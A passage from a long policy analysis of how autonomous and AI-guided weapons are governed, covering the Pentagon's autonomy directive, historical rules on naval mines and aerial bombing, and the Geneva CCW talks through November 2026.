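Tan's harder problem is where to draw the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. A brigade might send a swarm against such a formation, only for the tanks to scatter before the drones arrive twenty minutes later. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still pursuing a group that a person selected. If they are, the weapon is still semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If they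 are not, its makers have built an autonomous weapon without that review.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat the whole chain of software that finds and ranks targets as a weapon system. Under the current definitions, a drone counts as semi-autonomous even if its pilot follows every suggestion a program makes, because the pilot formally selects the target. The change would bring such programs under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it could also make reviewers responsible for intelligence software that serves many purposes.

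### Whether the Pentagon has changed the rule

Hegseth's AI memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But the memo does not seem to have repealed the directive. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update to the existing directive, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* treats the requirement as still part of it that month.

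*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The deadline, 3 September 2026, appears to have passed without a published revision. The memorandum asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but its instruction on the directive does not mention human judgement. A new version could therefore keep the directive's phrase about human judgement, drop it or define it differently.

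A dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company, shows that the administration wants the military, rather than its suppliers, to decide how AI is used in weapons. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in February Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that the June order tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit government use, and places accountability within the military chain of command. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a public rule, but without it, the wording of the directive matters more.

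The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put that wording into law by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If Congress passes it, a defence secretary could no longer drop the standard by revising a directive, though lawyers could still argue over what "appropriate" means.

Waivers are a less visible way to change practice. The Institute for Law & AI lists a waiver policy for autonomous weapons among the measures in a defence authorisation act. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days why it granted a waiver, for which weapon and for how long. The explanation may go into a classified annex, so although no waiver appears to have become public, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

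### Does review slow adoption?

Hegseth said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). His argument has force in a war like Ukraine's, where a countermeasure can make a drone useless within months, so a weapon that goes through a two-year review may be obsolete when it arrives. The drones that reach Ukrainian cities have also given American officials a reason to speed up their own defences. A task force spokesperson rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued corrected guidance in November to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently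 unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The autonomy directive is a weaker example of such delay. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it or the Pentagon had waived the requirement, so the review itself had not delayed anything. Misunderstanding of the directive may have done more harm than the review. A former official writing in War on the Rocks recalls that many people in the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, so some engineers may never have proposed one.

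A clear review process can even encourage developers. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who thought the 2023 revision would give commanders and project managers a green light because they would know which criteria to satisfy.

The case for review depends on whether soldiers will use a weapon they cannot trust. More testing would have delayed Ukraine's 2024 guidance kits, but it might have kept units from abandoning guidance when the kits missed. Reliability matters even more for software that chooses targets, because a failure can kill civilians or friendly troops as well as waste a drone.

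Current American practice gives reason to doubt that the military checks its AI systems too much. In an October 2026 review described by NPR, GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including weapons that identify targets. Officials on six projects had found risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

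Faster review would need more testers and more contact with users. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports an earlier GAO finding that Pentagon policies did not do enough to ensure early involvement of testers, repeated testing and collection of users' feedback as a design develops. Ukrainian units give that feedback whenever they fly, while the Gauntlets provide some of it twice a year. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's October recommendation to address the staff shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

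## Naval mines and bombing from aircraft, 1899 to 1923

Rules for weapons that strike without a person's final decision existed before the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Navies have used contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, since the nineteenth century. The crew that lays a mine chooses the place and time, as the team near Bakhmut reportedly did with its drones, but does not choose which ship it hits. States agreed limits on these mines in 1907, decades after navies began using them. They had banned bombing from the air in 1899, twelve years before a pilot first dropped a bomb from an aeroplane in war. Neither rule restrained armed forces much, but the limits on mines lasted longer than the bombing ban.

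### Mines adrift after Port Arthur

It is not clear who invented the naval mine, though some scholars credit China in the fourteenth century, according to *Naval mines* (2017), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross. By 1906 the major navies treated mines as ordinary equipment. The American army had an artillery division for mining harbours, Germany had several minelaying ships, and Britain had just moved its harbour mines from the army to the navy. Mines were cheaper than other ways of defending a port, and a navy with ships and trained sailors needed little reorganisation to use them.

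The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed how effective naval mines were. Mines sank the Russian flagship *Petropavlovsk* in April 1904 and two Japanese battleships on a single day in May. The two sides laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria, according to an American navy memorandum enclosed in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906).

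Chains held these mines in place, and the chains rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. If it broke near the seabed, the weight of the remaining chain held the mine just below the surface, out of sight. Ships reported only 100 to 150 drifting mines to Chinese ports, which the navy considered a small fraction of the total.

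In September 1905 an American squadron steamed from Chefoo to Shanghai. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China between 1904 and 1906. Six were Japanese and one was Russian. The other 12 were neutral: five Chinese, four British, two German and one American.

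The list leaves out small boats. China stated at the 1907 peace conference in The Hague that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to *The Peace Conference* (1907) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. Papers published by the U.S. Department of State show that Chinese officials had offered 2,000 taels of silver for a captured mine and put gunners on 11 merchant ships to hunt for mines. A member of the House of Lords complained that the Royal Navy was doing nothing about mines "floating broadcast on the high seas" (Hansard, 1905).

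### What states agreed in 1907

Merchants helped put mines on the diplomatic agenda. The Paris chamber of commerce complained about the danger, and in August 1906 the French government asked Washington whether it would support an international agreement. The Americans were willing to restrict mines but not to ban them, because they had a long coast to defend. Truman Newberry, the acting navy secretary, observed that people attack most new weapons on humanitarian grounds at first but eventually accept them.

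Newberry also thought that neutral countries had a right to demand safer mines, because engineers could certainly make a moored mine that became harmless when it broke loose. One method is a switch that stays closed only while the mooring pulls on it, so the firing circuit opens if the chain breaks. Newberry wanted to ban unmoored mines altogether. A draft from the Naval War College would have allowed them if they became harmless "after a limited time", and Newberry expected states to argue over what that meant.

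Britain proposed outlawing contact mines beyond territorial waters, partly to protect its own dominance at sea. Most states would not give up such an effective weapon. In August Germany, supported by Austria and Russia, resisted a Dutch compromise that required moored mines to become harmless in two hours, according to the Colonist's *The Peace Convention* (1907). The Spectator (1907) noted that Russia and Japan, which had laid the mines off Port Arthur, wanted to prohibit unmoored mines entirely.

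The result was *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its central rule replaced "limited time" with a limit of one hour, but most of the other articles contained loopholes.

| Article | Requirement | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unmoored mines become harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control; moored mines do so on breaking loose | The Dominican Republic and Siam (now Thailand) reserved on the one-hour rule |
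| 2 | No mines off enemy coasts and ports with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships | The layer can claim to be after warships too; Germany and France reserved even on this |
| 3 | Precautions for peaceful shipping, and warnings about mines nobody is watching | Warnings are due only when "military exigencies permit" |
| 5 | Each power removes its mines after the war | Powers promise only to "do their utmost" |
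| 6 | States with older mines convert them | "As soon as possible", with no deadline |
| 7 | The convention applies between its parties | It applies only if every state in the war is a party |

The Ottoman Empire exempted itself from far more, refusing to promise technical improvements that were "not yet universally known" or to accept any limit on how it defended the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907). In March 1915, Ottoman mines in the Dardanelles sank three British and French battleships.

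### How the mine rules fared in war

The convention came into force in January 1910, but under Article 7 it applied only if every belligerent was a party to it. Russia had never signed, so the convention did not legally apply to anyone once Russia entered the First World War on 1 August 1914. Italy, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire had signed but never ratified.

States still argued as if the 1907 convention applied. Soon after war broke out, the British Admiralty accused Germany of scattering mines over ordinary trade routes and complained that they did not become harmless as the convention required. The Admiralty added that Britain had not yet laid any mines itself, but in 1918 the British and American navies laid about 70,000 between Scotland and Norway to trap German submarines. These mines were moored, which made the barrier easier to reconcile with the 1907 rules than drifting mines,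 but it closed far more sea than the Port Arthur minefields had.

Drifting mines also returned to Chinese waters. In October 1914 mines from Kiaochow Bay, where Japan was besieging a German colony, blew up two Japanese coastal ships, according to the Dominion's *Floating Mines* (1914). Levie's *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972) concluded that the mining campaigns of both world wars showed how inadequate the 1907 controls were.

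The convention nonetheless influenced later law. Its weakest provision, Article 7, matters less if the other rules have become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the convention. The legal scholar Steven Haines, cited in *Naval mines*, believes they have, though only for contact mines. The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual repeatedly cites the convention as authority. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over the mining of Nicaragua's ports.

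In 1907, diplomats wrote a rule for mines triggered by contact. Naming the trigger let engineers follow the rule precisely, but it also meant that later engineers could make the rule obsolete by using a different trigger. Modern influence mines respond to a ship's magnetism or sound and don't need contact. Sweden proposed a new protocol on naval mines under the CCW, the UN convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons, but found little support.

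### A ban that came before the bombers

Russia put bombing from balloons on the programme of the first Hague conference in 1899. Armies had tried it only on a small scale, as in 1849, when Austria sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs over Venice, with little effect. The delegates banned attacks with explosives from balloons and any "new methods of a similar nature". That wording, in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, was wide enough to cover aeroplanes, which did not exist yet.

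The ban was limited to five years at the suggestion of William Crozier, an American army officer. Nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon in 1899, so bombing was likely to kill people at random. Crozier argued that later inventions might let aircraft strike precisely at the decisive point of a battle and so shorten it, and he did not want to ban them permanently.

The prohibition expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. The Wright brothers had flown less than two years earlier. In 1907 the second Hague conference renewed it until the end of a third conference, which never met, so the declaration is formally still in force. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, according to an ICRC passage quoted by Encyclopedia.pub. States had accepted the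 ban most readily when they had the least to give up, and France and Germany, which were building military airships, did not ratify the renewal.

### From Gavotti's lap to bomber groups

On 1 November 1911 Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti, an Italian pilot, threw four small bombs at a camp near Ain Zara in Libya, where Italy was fighting the Ottoman Empire. He steered with one hand and held a bomb on his lap with the other, according to letters quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. "Today I have decided to throw bombs from the aeroplane," he told his father. The Manchester Guardian reported that 2,000 Turkish soldiers had fled in all directions, and that Gavotti had planned "nothing more than an experiment". Airminded (2011), a blog on the history of air power, notes that Gavotti's own account differs slightly.

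In another passage from his letters, quoted in Historic Wings (2012), the pilot wrote that two boxes of bombs had arrived that day and that the pilots were expected to throw them, but that their superiors had sent no instructions. Someone behind the front had therefore thought of bombing and paid for the bombs, but left the method to the pilots, although the raid is usually treated as one pilot's idea. Officers similarly left the design of the gun trucks on Route 19 to the crews, so the raid resembles those trucks more than it resembles Ukraine's volunteer drones. The raid used a few bombs and required no reorganisation, because the aeroplane was already in Libya to scout.

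Gavotti broke no treaty on air bombing, because the 1899 ban had expired and Italy had not ratified its renewal. The 1907 rules of land warfare forbade attacks on undefended towns by any means, but his target was a military camp.

Airmen improvised again in August 1914. French crews dropped steel darts on marching troops, pilots on both sides carried grenades and modified artillery shells, and a German pilot dropped small bombs on Paris. In October a British naval pilot destroyed an airship in its shed at Düsseldorf. France organised its first bombing group that November, three years after Gavotti's raid. In June 1917 German bombers killed 162 people in London in a single attack. Public anger at the attack helped persuade the British government to create the Royal Air Force, the first large independent air service, in April 1918.

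Bombing therefore began as a cheap and easily adopted innovation, the sort that should spread quickly under Horowitz's theory. Within six years it required factories, trained navigators, large airfields and a separate service, as armies wanted much more from a weapon that was the same in principle.

When the war began, there were few treaty rules on fighting in the air and almost no custom, according to *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare*. The ban on attacking undefended places gave little protection because nothing prohibited the indiscriminate bombing of civilians in defended ones, the Peace Palace Library notes. A city that installed anti-aircraft guns to protect its people could lose its legal protection by doing so.

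### The draft air rules of 1923

After the war, six countries (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands) appointed a commission of jurists to fill the gap. It met in The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 and drafted the *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), whose second part covers air warfare. Article 24 would have allowed bombing only against a military objective, meaning a target whose destruction would give the attacker a distinct military advantage. It would also have forbidden attacks on objectives that crews could not hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately.

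No state adopted the rules in binding form. When a British member of parliament asked in 1930 what the government had done to ratify them, Frederick Montague, the junior air minister, replied that the powers had not been able to agree and that no steps had followed (Hansard, 1930). A U.S. Naval Institute article (1934) still called them the best thinking on the subject, but pointed out that they never defined aerial bombardment. Meanwhile Britain was bombing rebels in Iraq and France was doing the same in Syria.

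The idea of the military objective survived anyway. In 1977, the Additional Protocol that requires legal review of new weapons also introduced a general treaty rule limiting attacks to such objectives.

### Two lags that mean different things

The governance lag here depends heavily on which combat use and which rule count as the first.

| Starting point | Rule | Lag | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
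| Naval mines, mid-nineteenth century | 1907 convention | About 50 years | Void in the First World War, later influential |
| Mass drifting mines, 1904 | 1907 convention | Under 4 years, or 6 until it was in force | The same |
| Bombs from aeroplanes, November 1911 | 1899 declaration | Minus 12 years | Expired in 1905 |
| The same | 1907 declaration | Minus 4 years | Few great powers joined |
| The same | 1923 draft rules | 11 years | Never binding |
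| The same | 1977 Protocol | Almost 66 years | Binding on its parties |

By the strict definition, the lag was minus 12 years for bombing and plus 50 for mines, so bombing did much better. But a negative lag is of little use if the rule expires before anyone wants to break it. Diplomats wrote the mine convention late by any measure, though within four years of the harm that prompted it. Four differences between the weapons help to explain why the mine rules lasted longer.

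Drifting mines killed people from countries that were not at war. China, Britain, Germany and the United States had all lost ships to them, and all four had delegates at The Hague. Early bombs fell on enemy soldiers and, in the 1920s, on colonial populations with no vote at any conference. During the First World War, governments whose citizens were killed by bombs could and did retaliate. A neutral government cannot retaliate in the same way, so it has more reason to want a rule.

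States also gave up only weapons they had little use for. Newberry thought that torpedoes could already do most of what unmoored mines could, so navies lost little when those mines were restricted. They kept moored mines, which were more useful. Bombing from balloons was easy to ban in 1899 because it was nearly useless. By 1923 several air forces hoped that bombers could win wars, and a rule confining them to military objectives threatened the main argument for an independent air force.

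A switch could also make a mine safer without making it less deadly to an enemy ship, and Newberry thought that the American navy could adapt its own mines without difficulty. Bomber crews in 1923 had no comparable fix. They could not reliably hit a factory from a safe height, so a duty to spare the houses around it was in practice a duty not to bomb it.

The last difference is in what outsiders could check. The mine rule concerned how a weapon was built, so anyone who recovered a drifting mine could open it and see whether it had disarmed itself, although the State Department thought it impossible to prove which side had laid a particular mine. The bombing rule concerned what a pilot intended. Everyone knew who had bombed London, but nobody could tell from the rubble whether the crews had been aiming at the docks.

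Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured regulating mines and almost none favoured regulating bombing from aircraft. The rule on mines still failed in wartime, which is a reason not to expect much from such rules even when most conditions are favourable. Article 7 explains part of the failure, but states had chosen to include it.

### Which conditions hold for drones with AI guidance

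Guided drones mostly kill soldiers and civilians of the two countries at war, so few outside governments have suffered as the neutral shipping nations did after 1904. The nearest equivalent is the damage to the German Embassy in Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and it is uncertain whether software chose that building. Guidance is cheap and, if CSIS's estimates are right, very useful, so neither Ukraine nor Russia is likely to give it up while the other keeps it. A ban on terminal guidance would therefore meet the same resistance as Britain's proposal to clear mines from the open sea.

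A narrower rule, like the one for unmoored mines, might require armies to give up less. It would cover only drones that select their own targets, which remain a small minority and have not clearly performed better than drones whose pilots choose the targets. That may change quickly if software improves, and it would then be too late to agree on a restriction that takes little away from armies, as happened with bombing between 1899 and 1907.

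Manufacturers can partly solve the problem by giving a drone a timer and a boundary, as the Pentagon's directive already calls for. The one-hour rule would do little for a quadcopter, because its battery rarely lasts that long. A mine is dangerous because it remains active, but a drone that hunts for only ten minutes may still mistake a minivan for a troop carrier, and no switch prevents that. A time limit would matter more for weapons like the sentry drones that The Fourth Law plans, which would wait in front of a trench much as a mine waits in a channel.

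Checking compliance would be harder than with mines, because a drone's confirmation step is only software and the explosion usually destroys the memory. Some hardware does leave evidence. Ukrainian examiners noticed when the V2U no longer carried a modem, so investigators could enforce a rule requiring a working link on every attack drone in roughly the way they could have checked a mine's mooring switch. But a safety switch did not reduce a navy's ability to sink enemy ships, whereas an army that kept the link on its drones would lose some of them to every working jammer, unless it could run a cable to them instead.

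## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon. One covers blinding lasers (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Diplomats have mostly argued over whether autonomous weapons should have their own protocol. The most detailed public account of the talks is Magnus Løvold's newsletter, published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

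The CCW's 128 parties act only by consensus, while many other international bodies vote when they cannot agree. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into a requirement that one state can exploit (cited in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

The rationale for the consensus rule is that a weapons treaty achieves little if the states that own the weapons stay out. In 1995 the parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind, before armies had fielded them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. A protocol binds only states that separately accept it, so the United States or Russia could let others write one and decline to join. Both still have reasons to block a protocol, because a treaty can stigmatise a weapon, change what allies will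 buy and, over decades, become customary law.

### Thirteen years of talks, set against the battlefield

| Date | Step in the talks | In combat use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Parties agree to discuss the subject | Automatic guns that defend ships against missiles |
| 2017 | A formal Group of Governmental Experts first meets | Hobby drones that armed groups fly by hand |
| December 2021 | Review Conference ends without a mandate for a ban | Possibly the Kargu-2, in Libya in 2020 |
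| November 2023 | Parties ask the experts for "elements of an instrument" | Piloted FPV drones; ambiguous reports of strikes without human approval |
| September 2025 | 42 states call the draft ready for negotiation | Terminal guidance on both sides in Ukraine; Russia's V2U |
| September 2026 | The experts adopt a weakened report | More than 70 Ukrainian systems with AI or machine vision |
| November 2026 | Review Conference agrees to "elaborate" an instrument | The same, and Russian jet drones that may choose their own targets |

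The talks had already failed once before guided drones emerged from the war in Ukraine. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, reports that the 2021 conference ended eight years of debate without a ban because countries including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel opposed one. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options delegations had put forward in those years: a binding treaty, a non-binding document, a clarification of existing law, or no new measures.

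The 2023 mandate avoided that choice. Under it, the experts were to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could write a rule's content before anyone decided whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

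Formal meetings moved slowly. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that the parties cut their November 2025 annual meeting from three days to one and that it lasted 31 minutes. At that meeting, the parties gave the experts two five-day sessions for 2026.

### How the September report lost its safeguards

At the last session, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the chair's draft as it stood or in a stronger form. It valued the draft for combining prohibitions with regulations and for emphasizing the human role. On the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks continue past a deadline, and moved the meeting to another room. UN staff had switched off the cameras, and civil society observers had to leave.

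The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the text that day. About ten lawyers on each side made changes so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up, according to the Post's account as relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) combines the Post's list of deletions with one from Human Rights Watch.

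| Deleted or narrowed | What it would have meant in practice |
|---|---|
| Human review of military targets that AI identifies | Something close to a rule of human approval |
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | Armies would have to know how a weapon behaves before using it |
| Explainability and traceability | Investigators could reconstruct why a weapon struck |
| Design and development | Duties would begin with the manufacturer, not on the battlefield |
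| International law in general, now only humanitarian law | Human rights law would also count |
| Ethical considerations | Users would have to weigh more than legality |

The Post based its account on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. The American and Russian governments did not comment. Other states accepted the deletions, presumably because refusing would have left them with no report after three years' work. The final version still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, and restricts weapons that cannot operate within it. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules.

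The United States deleted language from the international text that roughly matches the Pentagon's own directive, which requires that a weapon behave as commanders expect. The deletions are therefore hard to explain by their content. The United States seems to object to other states having a say in the standard.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty arrived in November with two proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol, both in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

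Russia's first objections were about procedure. The European Union has attended the CCW as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, Russia insisted that observers speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and that the slot end if any state complained. Two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda. The United States also objected to the Russian conditions. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference.

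Once discussion began, a clear majority backed Schialer's timetable. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign has an interest in a high number, but if all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what then happened to the wording.

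| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law, and to develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then one without that presumption |
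| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |
| Saturday, just before 5:00 | The conference adopts the weaker mandate |

Each change had a legal meaning. A protocol binds the states that join it, while an "instrument" can be a political declaration. States that negotiate are working towards an agreement, but experts who elaborate a text need only produce a draft. "Prohibitions and restrictions" echoed the convention's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to it. Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That account comes from people outside the closed meeting, but the final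 wording is consistent with it.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026.

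The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, since the experts must now write an instrument and not only elements of one. Whether it will be legally binding is as undecided as it was three years ago, and Russia or the United States can block a decision again in 2028.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Part of this argument is sound, because a commander who released self-targeting drones over a crowded market today would be committing a crime and could be prosecuted without a new treaty. A ban could also outlaw software that may one day recognise a bus more reliably than a tired pilot looking at a poor image.

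Most governments at the conference replied that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The law sets out what people must judge before a strike, but not how far in advance they may judge it. Suppose a commander sees an empty road at 14:00 and sends a drone to hunt vehicles there for ten minutes. At 14:08 a bus arrives, and the drone strikes it. An attacker who discovers that a target is civilian must call off the attack, but nobody is watching the road to discover this.

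Whether the commander broke the law depends on what counts as the attack. If it was the launch, the commander made a reasonable judgement at 14:00 and hitting the bus was an accident. If each strike is a separate attack, someone had to assess the bus at 14:08, and a drone without a radio link can almost never be used lawfully where civilians may appear. Both readings are defensible, and no international court has chosen between them. A treaty could settle this by limiting how long and how widely a drone may search after a person's last decision.

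Russia's conduct at the conference also weakens its claim that existing law is sufficient. The Friday proposal would mainly have specified and codified that law, so a state that holds this view should have found it easy to accept. Russia still would not agree to a mandate to negotiate.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or explain. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limit the duration, area and scale of an attack. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians and a person is able to intervene. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued midway through the Review Conference, called on states to "act now" to preserve meaningful human control.

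The ban on targeting people is the most persuasive part. A tank can be recognised by its shape and is a military objective wherever it stands, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on whether they are injured or surrendering. Armies would also resist this part most, since Ukraine's points scheme doubled the reward for hitting Russian soldiers in 2025. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the legal-review rule, noted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the draft elements contained no such ban, and it did not expect one soon.

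### Voluntary norms and Ukraine's position

The United States prefers voluntary norms. The best argument for them is that they can change as fast as the technology, whereas a treaty written for the sensors of 2028 might be as dated by 2040 as a mine rule that covers only contact triggers. American officials also doubt that a treaty would bind everyone equally. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes this argument about AI rules in general, using evidence from trade to argue that American courts enforce treaties while China accepts the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. Weapons rules are harder to enforce than trade rules, because violations are harder to notice than a blocked shipment.

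Recent American votes make this preference look less firm. In 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The resolution asked for little more than a three-day exchange of views in 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no, and that the American delegation saw a risk of moving towards a global governance regime.

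At a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of shared principles, according to Capacity. The United States and China did not sign, even though the declaration was non-binding. BTW Media quotes Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, describing a "prisoner's dilemma" in which states favour the principles but fear that their rivals will ignore them. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that middle powers should continue the summits without the United States and China, mainly to help other countries build expertise.

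Ukraine did sign, and President Zelensky has called for a general slowdown, but Ukraine was not one of the seven countries that proposed a treaty. These positions are consistent if Ukraine wants only a limit that also binds Russia.

The form of a treaty therefore matters to Ukraine. Under the CCW's general terms, a protocol binds a party in its dealings with other parties, and with an enemy outside the protocol only if that enemy accepts and applies it. Ukraine could join a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons and remain free to use them against Russia until Russia accepted the same rules. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has no such exception, because its members promise never to use the mines under any circumstances.

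### Ways around the veto

The General Assembly decides by vote. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported its resolution on autonomous weapons, far more than the 98 that Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva three weeks later. Some of the difference comes from the Assembly's larger membership of 193 states. The rest is probably because a resolution of this kind creates no legal duty, so voting for it commits a state to little.

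The Assembly can also produce treaties. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. It later convened the conference that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Willing states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, outside the UN forum. Many governments thought the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines were too weak, so Canada invited them to write a ban, which they signed 14 months later, in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, after the CCW had failed to start negotiations, and states agreed on a text 15 months later. In November 2026, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a similar "parallel process" for autonomous weapons.

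The United States, Russia and China have not joined either the landmine treaty or the cluster munition treaty. Supporters of the treaties answer that they stigmatised the weapons even in countries that did not sign, and that many manufacturers stopped making them. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and Ukraine declared its own participation suspended. All six had accepted the ban in more peaceful years. Guided drones would be harder to give up than mines, because they are already central to how Ukraine fights.

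### Checking whether a person approved

Any treaty would have to account for software updates that can remove a drone's confirmation step. Inspectors could not learn how an army used its drones by counting them. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so inspectors would also lack an agreed standard for what to look for.

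Inspecting the software would prove little, because the same program may contain both modes, with a single setting to switch between them, and a crew can change the setting an hour after the inspectors leave. Most producers would also oppose sharing their software, because an enemy who knows how it recognizes targets also knows how to fool it. At the September session Turkey, which has a large drone industry, asked the chair to record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

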